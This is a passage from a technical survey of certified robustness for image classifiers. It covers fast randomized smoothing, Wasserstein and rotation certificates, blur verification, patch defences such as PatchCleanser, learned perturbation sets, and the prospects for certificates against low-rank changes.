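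For nuclear-norm attacks, the corresponding divisor would be the largest l_2 length that a rank-one pattern of size 1 can have after projection. This divisor cannot exceed 1, but it is hard to find a subspace that makes it well below 1 and keeps accuracy high.

### Faster certificates in 2026

Smoothing still takes tens of thousands of passes through the network for each image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of these passes with an approximation. It treats all layers except the last as linear near the image, which gives an approximately Gaussian distribution for the class scores. It then converts this Gaussian to a distribution over class probabilities and draws the samples from that, without running the network again.

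On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Lin and colleagues report higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing, with nearly a tenth of the computation per image. On small devices such as a Raspberry Pi 4, certification was up to 494 times as fast. The method also does not require training the network on noisy images, which ordinary smoothing needs in practice.

This guarantee depends on more assumptions than that of Cohen and colleagues. The confidence bound accounts for sampling error when drawing from the approximate distribution, but the radius is reliable only if that distribution is close enough to the network's true behaviour under noise. Linear approximations work best for small changes, but Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical l_2 length of about 14 on a CIFAR-10 image. Lin and colleagues justify the certificate theoretically, but it would be sensible to compare its vote shares with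 those from direct sampling before relying on it.

The new method still certifies l_2 balls, so any nuclear-norm guarantee derived from it is faster to compute but no larger for the same vote.

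## Certificates for moved pixels, image transformations and patches

Researchers can certify classifiers against ten-degree rotations of a photograph, even though such a rotation usually changes the image by much more than any certified l_2 radius. The angle is a single number, so the set of rotated images is tiny compared with a ball in pixel space. Other large changes also have short descriptions, such as brightness flowing between neighbouring pixels, a blur of a given strength or a patch at some position. A certificate can use such a description, but then it covers only changes that fit the description.

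### Brightness flowing between neighbouring pixels

Within a tiny Wasserstein radius, an attacker can change any single pixel completely, so certificates that start from a range of values for each pixel fail. *Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) avoids pixel ranges by describing a change to an image as a set of flows. A flow is the amount of brightness crossing the border between two neighbouring pixels, and a 28 by 28 MNIST image has 1,512 such borders.

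If distance counts only horizontal and vertical steps, the Wasserstein distance between two images is the smallest total flow between neighbouring pixels that turns one image into the other. In the row of pixels (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), moving 0.1 from the first pixel to the last sends 0.1 across each of three borders, so the total flow is 0.3. This total is a sum of absolute amounts, which is an l_1 norm, so Levine and Feizi could reuse an existing l_1 certificate. They add Laplace noise to every flow, apply the noisy flows to the image, and take a majority vote of the classifier's predictions over many such copies.

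If the noise on each flow has standard deviation σ and the winning class gets a share of at least p, the prediction is constant within the Wasserstein radius

R = (σ/4) · ln( p / (1 − p) ).

For σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.0115. The formula includes a loss of up to a factor of √2, because the attack by Wong and colleagues is defined using straight-line distance, while the flows can only move horizontally and vertically between pixels.

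Adding Laplace noise directly to the pixels also gives a Wasserstein certificate, and for the same vote its radius is only a factor of √2 smaller. The difference was larger in Levine and Feizi's experiments on MNIST, where the best median certified radius was 0.0132 with noise on the flows and 0.0062 with noise on the pixels. The median certified radius is the largest radius at which at least half the test images are correctly classified and certified.

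This is because networks are more accurate under flow noise than under pixel noise. At σ = 0.02, the underlying network classified 79.7% of noisy images correctly with flow noise and 67.1% with pixel noise. Flows inside a region don't change its total brightness, so only flows across its edge add noise to that total. For a 14 by 14 region in the middle of an image, the variance of the total is 196σ² with pixel noise and 56σ² with flow noise.

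These radii are still very small. On a digit whose pixel values add up to 100, a radius of 0.0132 corresponds to moving the brightness of 1.3 white pixels by one position. The best median on CIFAR-10 was 0.00022. For one channel with an average brightness of 0.5, scaled to sum to 1, that corresponds to moving about a tenth of one white pixel's brightness by one position.

The smoothed MNIST classifier withstood the attack by Wong and colleagues up to a median radius about a hundred times its median certified radius. The attack's loose projections may account for part of this gap. The certificate accounts for much of the rest, because with 10,000 noisy copies at 95% confidence and σ = 0.01, the certified radius cannot exceed about 0.02, even if every copy gets the same label. Ten times as many copies would raise this limit by less than 0.006.

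In one dimension there is only one set of flows between two signals, and the conversion to l_1 loses nothing. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) applied the method to such data and still found limited success, with some gain in accuracy against small attacks but no reasonable defence at a distance of about 0.06.

### Bounding each pixel as a function of the angle

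For a rotation, the attacker chooses an angle, which determines every pixel of the new image. A rotated pixel usually falls between the original grid positions, so software computes its value by interpolating between the four nearest pixels. This makes the pixel values a nonlinear function of the angle, which a verifier that works with linear bounds cannot use directly.

Balunović and colleagues solved the problem in 2019 with DeepG, which encloses each pixel's brightness between two straight lines. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues describe its three steps in *Certified geometric robustness* (2026). Suppose one pixel has brightness 0.40, 0.46 and 0.50 at rotation angles of 0, 0.5 and 1 degree.

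1. Fit a line that lies below the sampled values and as close to them as possible. In this case, it is 0.40 + 0.10θ, where θ is the angle. The line might still cross the true curve between samples.
2. Bound how fast the gap between the curve and the line can change. Suppose that the bound is 0.1 per degree.
3. Lower the line enough to make it safe everywhere. If the interval is divided into ten pieces, no angle is more than 0.05 degrees from the middle of a piece, so the gap can be at most 0.005 smaller than at the nearest midpoint. If the smallest gap at any midpoint is 0.001, lowering the line by 0.004 is enough.

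A second line bounds the pixel from above in the same way. DeepG then passes the bounds for all pixels to a verifier based on linear relaxation, which *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) identifies as DeepPoly. Because every line uses the same θ, the verifier can account for how the pixels change together, which it could not do with a separate range for each pixel.

The lines fit better over short intervals, so it helps to divide the range of angles and certify each part. For rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, DeepG certified 86 of 100 MNIST images when it used intervals of 6 degrees. With intervals of 1 degree it certified 98, which were all the images that the network classified correctly without rotation. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10 degrees, it certified 65 of the 74 images that the network classified correctly.

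DeepG took 2,390 seconds per image to compute the CIFAR-10 certificates. Super-DeepG, by Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, obtains the same 65% in 7.6 seconds, or 1.9 with fewer sampled angles. It replaces DeepG's iterative searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. The hardware contributed to the speed-up, since Super-DeepG ran on a graphics processor and DeepG did not.

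*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) instead trained networks to be easy to certify and checked them with FGV, a faster but cruder verifier. FGV relies heavily on this training. On networks trained for FGV, both verifiers certify about 63% of CIFAR-10 images in about one second each. On the network from the DeepG experiments, FGV certified at most 23%, however finely it divided the angles.

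Larger images are still difficult to certify. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, Super-DeepG certified 18 of 100 images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, using a network without geometric training.

### Averaging over the transformation's settings

Randomized smoothing can also add noise to the parameters of a transformation instead of the pixels. To protect a classifier against blur, for example, the defender blurs many copies of the input by random amounts and uses the classifier's most common prediction.

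The proof depends on what happens when the defender blurs an image that the attacker has already blurred. Blurring with a Gaussian kernel of variance α, in squared pixels, and then with one of variance β is the same as blurring once with variance α + β. The attack therefore only shifts the defender's random blur variance, just as an ordinary perturbation shifts Gaussian pixel noise. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice, with any two settings, is equivalent to applying it once with another setting.

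The amount of blur cannot be negative, so an exponential distribution is a natural choice for the noise. If its mean is m and the winning class gets a share p of the vote, the general theorem in *TSS* guarantees the prediction for every α below

m · ln( 1 / (2(1 − p)) ).

With m = 10, a vote of 90% covers α up to about 16, and a vote of 99% up to about 39. Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation would give 12.8 and 23.3 by the usual formula.

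Rotation is not resolvable, because rotating an image by 15 degrees twice makes the software interpolate twice and gives a slightly different picture from rotating it once by 30 degrees. Li, Rimanic and colleagues therefore return to Gaussian pixel noise. They rotate the image to a series of closely spaced angles and compute an ordinary l_2 certificate at each one. If every image at an intermediate angle lies within the certified distance of a sampled image, the whole range is certified.

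Certifying a range of rotations from a series of sampled angles requires a bound on the interpolation error, the largest l_2 distance from any rotated image to the nearest sampled one. The method computes this bound by measuring distances at a second, much finer series of angles and adding a margin for how quickly the distance can change between them. Only images from the first series have to go through the network, which makes the method practical. One CIFAR-10 setting used 556 angles in the first series and divided each gap between them with 200 more. The network may still have to classify up to 10,000 noisy copies of each of the 556 images, but the program moves on as soon as it has enough votes.

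The table gives results for 500 ImageNet images. The undefended network classified 74.4% of the unaltered images correctly. The last two columns show accuracy under the strongest attacks that Li, Rimanic and colleagues adapted to each transformation.

| Transformation | Range | Certified | TSS network under attack | Undefended network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | variance up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
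| Brightness | up to 40% either way | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Shift | up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Rotation | up to 30 degrees either way | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling | up to 30% either way | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

For blur and brightness, certified accuracy is within about one percentage point of the accuracy under attack, and the defence is a large improvement over the undefended network. For rotation it is hardly an improvement, and for scaling the undefended network does better under attack. Each attack has only one setting to search, so it is unlikely to have missed many successful perturbations. For a user who only cares about scaling, the pixel noise needed for the l_2 certificates probably reduces accuracy by more than the certificates justify.

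On CIFAR-10, TSS certified 63.6% of images for rotations of up to 30 degrees, compared with 10.6% for DeepG. At 10 degrees, TSS certified 70.6% and DeepG 62.5%. The TSS guarantee is statistical, with an error rate of at most 0.1% per certificate, while DeepG's is deterministic.

A rotation certificate covers only exact rotations, so it no longer applies if an attacker rotates the picture and then alters one pixel slightly. Li, Rimanic and colleagues address this by also certifying small l_2 perturbations of the transformed image. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, brightness changes of up to 20% and any further perturbation with an l_2 norm of up to 0.05, certified accuracy was 55.2% on CIFAR-10 and 26.6% on ImageNet. The l_2 norm never exceeds the nuclear norm summed over the channels, so this certificate also covers perturbations with a summed nuclear norm of up to 0.05 on top of the rotation.

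### Motion blur as an extra layer

Blurring an image is a convolution, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The weights form a small grid called a kernel, and the blurred image is linear in them, a property that rotation lacks. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, use this linearity to certify networks against camera shake.

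They define a strength z from 0 to 1 and interpolate the kernel linearly between one that leaves the image unchanged and one that blurs it fully. If three neighbouring pixels have the values 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, and the full blur averages all three, the middle pixel has the value 0.8 − 0.3z, which falls from 0.8 to 0.5 as z rises. Every pixel has a similar linear formula, so one linear layer placed in front of the network can represent the whole perturbation. The new network has z as its only input, and an ordinary verifier can analyse it.

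Approximation begins only at the network, whereas DeepG first has to enclose a curve between lines. The verifier can also divide the range of z into shorter pieces until the bounds are tight enough. Brückner and Lomuscio tested 50 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-18 with 11.7 million parameters. The table shows how many images they verified for every strength from zero up to the stated maximum.

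| Kernel size and maximum strength | Box blur | Sharpening | Motion blur, 0° | Motion blur, 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3, 0.2 | 46 | 46 | 47 | 46 |
| 3 by 3, 1.0 | 32 | 46 | 42 | 40 |
| 9 by 9, 0.2 | 46 | 46 | 45 | 46 |
| 9 by 9, 1.0 | 10 | 40 | 19 | 17 |

The program found a strength at which the network gave the wrong label for every image it could not verify. These numbers are therefore the network's exact robustness on the 50 images, which certificates for norm balls rarely achieve on a network of this size. Verification also showed that robustness depended on the direction of the blur, which an average over directions would have hidden. On small MNIST networks with the largest kernel, 36 of 45 images were safe against full motion blur at 90 degrees, but only 13 at 135 degrees.

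To cover every kernel of a given size with weights between 0 and 1, an earlier method let each pixel vary independently between the darkest and brightest values in its neighbourhood. When Brückner and Lomuscio ran it on their test networks, it verified nothing, even for 3 by 3 kernels. Most of the failures came with counterexamples, but these may combine pixel values that no single kernel could produce.

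Two newer projects aim for guarantees that cover more than one chosen kernel but not every possible kernel. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2026) addresses coordinated changes such as filters. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* covers continuous families of kernels and combines them with independent noise on each pixel, so a verifier can handle both together.

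### Changes that only look like blur

A blur certificate covers only images that the stated kernels can produce from the original. It therefore does not protect against the nuclear-norm perturbations of Kazemi and colleagues, even though they describe these perturbations as resembling blur.

Apart from effects at the border, blurring leaves a plain grey image unchanged because it averages each pixel with identical neighbours. A blur certificate for that image therefore covers only the original, while a nuclear-norm attacker can add a faint stripe or a gradual fade. The blurred versions of an ordinary photograph form a curve with one point for each blur strength, and adding a perturbation that FWnucl builds from the network's gradients will almost certainly not produce an image on that curve.

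Conversely, blur can produce a far larger change than any nuclear-norm perturbation in the experiments. If each pixel in a 32 by 32 channel of alternating black and white columns is averaged with its left and right neighbours, white pixels drop to one third and black pixels rise to two thirds. Every pixel away from the edges changes by two thirds, and the perturbation has rank one and a nuclear norm of about 21. A blur certificate could cover this perturbation, but it would not cover a change of 0.01 in one pixel.

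Adding a small norm ball around each blurred image, as TSS does for rotation, would cover low-rank changes up to the radius of the ball. For those changes, the guarantee would be no stronger than the corresponding norm certificate.

### Counting the crops and masks that a patch can reach

A patch attacker may change every pixel inside a small square by any amount and choose where to put the square. The perturbation can have a large l_p norm, but most of the image stays intact. Defences exploit this by classifying many partial views of the image and counting how many the patch could affect.

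Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, have the network classify a fixed set of partial images and take a vote. For example, an image 32 pixels wide can give 32 partial images, each showing a vertical band of 4 columns that wraps round at the edge. A patch 5 pixels wide overlaps 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of the bands. At worst, 8 votes move from the winning class to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by 16. The result is therefore safe at 25 votes to 7 but not at 23 to 9.

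The set of views is fixed, so the certificate is deterministic and needs no confidence level. For 5 by 5 patches on CIFAR-10, the method certified about 57.6% of images, with a clean accuracy of 83.8%. The earlier interval-bound approach certified at most 30.3%, with a clean accuracy of 47.8%.

*PatchCleanser* (2021) works with any classifier because it hides part of the image instead of showing only part of it. The defender prepares a set of masks such that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is. According to *PatchCURE* (2023), a mask that moves across the image in steps of s pixels must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide to cover a patch of width p. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image and steps of 33 pixels, the mask must be 64 pixels wide. Six positions in each direction are enough, for a total of 36 masks.

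The defender does not know which mask covers the patch. PatchCleanser finds out with two rounds of masking:

1. Classify the image under each mask in turn. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask that gave a minority label and add every other mask to it. If all these doubly masked images keep the minority label, return it. If no minority label passes, return the majority label.

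To certify a clean image, the defender checks that the network gives the correct label under every pair of masks. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) explains why this is enough. Whatever the attacker puts in the patch, one mask hides it completely, and the network's label under that mask is correct. If the first round is unanimous, the shared label is therefore correct. If a wrong label is tested in the second round, adding the mask that hides the patch restores the correct label, so the wrong one fails the test. If the correct label is in the minority, it passes the test.

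*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser reached 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 62.1% certified accuracy for a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. This certified accuracy is far above those for rotation or for l_2 balls of radius 1 on the same dataset, but the perturbation sets are too different for a direct comparison.

The certificate fails when a mask hides the features the network uses to classify the image. Traffic signs are a hard test because many differ only in a small central symbol. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena and Verma (2026) found that PatchCleanser with a normally trained network certified between 1.7% and 4.8% of images in a German traffic-sign dataset. They then trained the network on images with two random masks from the defence's set, choosing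 masks over the centre more often. For a ResNet-50, this raised certified accuracy from 4.8% to 60.0% without changing the proof. Accuracy under patch attacks rose from 74.6% to 85.7%, so the retrained network's true robust accuracy is between 60.0% and 85.7%.

Other recent work extends the method. *CertMask* (2025) designs its masks so that the computation needed for certification grows linearly with the number of masks, whereas the number of mask pairs in PatchCleanser grows quadratically. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) adapts double masking to classifiers that assign several labels to one image. *MRCert* (2026) certifies an image that may already contain a patch when it reaches the deployed system. PatchCleanser's check requires the clean image, which a defender has in a test set but not in deployment.

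All these guarantees depend on the size of the patch. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that PatchGuard, an earlier defence, has no guarantee if the patch is even slightly larger than planned. *CertMask* leaves patches of unknown size to future work.

Patch certificates cover some low-rank changes. A 5 by 5 patch alters only five rows, so its perturbation has rank at most five in each channel, and the certificate places no limit on its nuclear norm. But even the group version of FWnucl usually alters far more than the patch's 25 pixels.

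### Sets learned from examples

A defender who has pictures from before and after a change can train a generative model to reproduce it, even when no formula describes the change, as with fog on a windscreen or different lighting on a face. Wong and Kolter (2020) use a conditional variational autoencoder for this in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*. Its decoder takes an image and a short list of numbers, called the latent code, and returns an altered image. The perturbation set contains every image the decoder produces from codes within a chosen l_2 radius.

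That turns an undefined set into an ordinary ball in the space of codes. A defender can search the ball with PGD, or add Gaussian noise to the code and apply the smoothing theorem of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. With smoothing, every image whose code lies within the certified radius gets the same label.

Wong and Kolter trained one such model on common corruptions of CIFAR-10 images. A network trained to resist l_2 perturbations had 90.8% accuracy on ordinary images, but its robust accuracy on three sizes of the learned set was 58.4%, 48.1% and 20.6%. An l_infinity-trained network did slightly better, with 60.2%, 50.7% and 23.6%. Norm-based training evidently gives little protection against the more severe corruptions.

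The certificate covers only changes that the decoder can produce. It does not cover a real foggy image if that kind of fog was missing from the training pairs, or if the decoder can only produce a smoother version of it. If the closest image the decoder can produce is at an l_2 distance of 0.3 from the real one, the defender needs a further certificate with an l_2 radius of more than 0.3 around every image in the learned set. A radius in code space also has no unit that a user could check, unlike an angle or a blur width.

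Smoothing over blur works on an image that the attacker has already blurred, because two successive blurs are equivalent to a single blur. Transformations produced by a learned decoder may not combine this way, so a defender who receives only the altered image may have to recover the original and its code before the certificate applies.

*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) gives deterministic certificates using a piecewise-linear generator, whose outputs a verifier can track exactly. For rotations and shifts of 100 MNIST images, its pixel ranges were about 40% narrower than DeepG's. However, they contain only the images the generator has learned to produce, whereas DeepG's ranges provably contain every rotated image.

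In safety engineering, a network is sometimes used to approximate a known formula. The wildfire detector in *veriFIRE* (2026) has to tolerate its sensor's blur, which the manufacturer describes with equations that verifiers cannot handle. The developers train a network to approximate these equations from four parameters and place it in front of the detector. They argue that the network's error is negligible compared with the sensor's noise. This approach is more convincing than using a perturbation set learned from photographs alone, because the developers can generate as many exact examples as they like and measure the error.

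*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) learns a separate set for each image without a generative model. The method finds the 500 most similar images in a dataset, computes the main directions in which they vary, and adds more noise along directions with more variation. The certified set is an ellipsoid within those directions. For classifying whether people in photographs are smiling, certified accuracy at σ = 0.5 was 92%, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing.

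This comparison favours the new method. The same σ gives different amounts of noise in the two methods, because Niazi and colleagues multiply it by the local variation. They also did not train the networks on noisy images, although ordinary smoothing needs this training in practice, and they used only 100 test images. A result of 45% on a two-class task suggests that the network's output no longer depended on the image.

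The ellipsoid also has zero width outside the chosen directions. There are at most 500 of these among tens of thousands of pixel values, so an attacker's perturbation will almost always fall outside the ellipsoid. Niazi and colleagues accept this because they aim for robustness to natural variation, not to an adversary. Like *ANCER*, the method adapts its noise to each image, so the certificate does not apply if the system looks up new neighbours for an altered image.

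### A route to certificates for low-rank changes

Certification is easy if the defender knows the patterns that a low-rank attacker will use. Suppose that every perturbation of a 32 by 32 channel combines three fixed row profiles with three fixed column profiles, each set orthonormal. A 3 by 3 matrix then describes each perturbation and has the same nuclear norm as the full perturbation, so the attacker's budget is also simple to state.

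Both methods for blur would work. A verifier could place a linear layer with nine inputs in front of the network, as Brückner and Lomuscio do with one input. A smoothed classifier could add noise only to the nine numbers. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 on all 1,024 pixels has a typical length of 16, and noise of that length on nine numbers has σ = 5.3. With a vote of 90%, the certified radius would rise from 0.64 to 6.8, if the network could still recognise the images under such concentrated noise. The guarantee would cover only combinations of those profiles, unless the classifier also projected its input onto them.

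TSS's brightness certificate is an example of a certificate for a single known pattern. Raising every pixel of a 224 by 224 channel by 0.4 is a rank-one change with a nuclear norm of about 90, and TSS certifies 70% of ImageNet images against it. No certificate for a full norm ball has a radius close to that.

FWnucl computes new profiles from the gradient at every step, so it does not keep to known patterns. Rank-one perturbations of a 32 by 32 channel have 63 free parameters, and rank-three perturbations have 183. Dividing each of 63 ranges into two parts would give about nine billion billion cases, so splitting the ranges as for a blur strength or an angle is infeasible. Estimating likely patterns from earlier attacks would not help either, since an attacker who knew the estimate could choose other patterns.

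Counting votes fails against rank-one patterns for a similar reason. A patch leaves most crops unchanged, but a rank-one pattern can change every pixel, and therefore every crop and every image with one part masked.

The flow method is hard to extend to the nuclear norm, even though the nuclear norm is an l_1 norm of singular values. Levine and Feizi rely on a short, fixed list of elementary moves, one for each border between pixels, whereas the elementary moves for the nuclear norm are the infinitely many rank-one patterns. Using single-pixel changes instead would give a fixed list, but a flat change of nuclear norm 1 would then count as 32. A longer list would reduce this overestimate, but independent noise on very many evenly spread patterns adds up to nearly Gaussian noise on the pixels, which brings back the ordinary l_2 certificate.

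The remaining option is to treat all the patterns together by applying linear relaxation to the whole nuclear-norm ball. Verification then does not depend on which profiles the attacker chooses, because the spectral norm of the verifier's coefficients already accounts for the worst ones.
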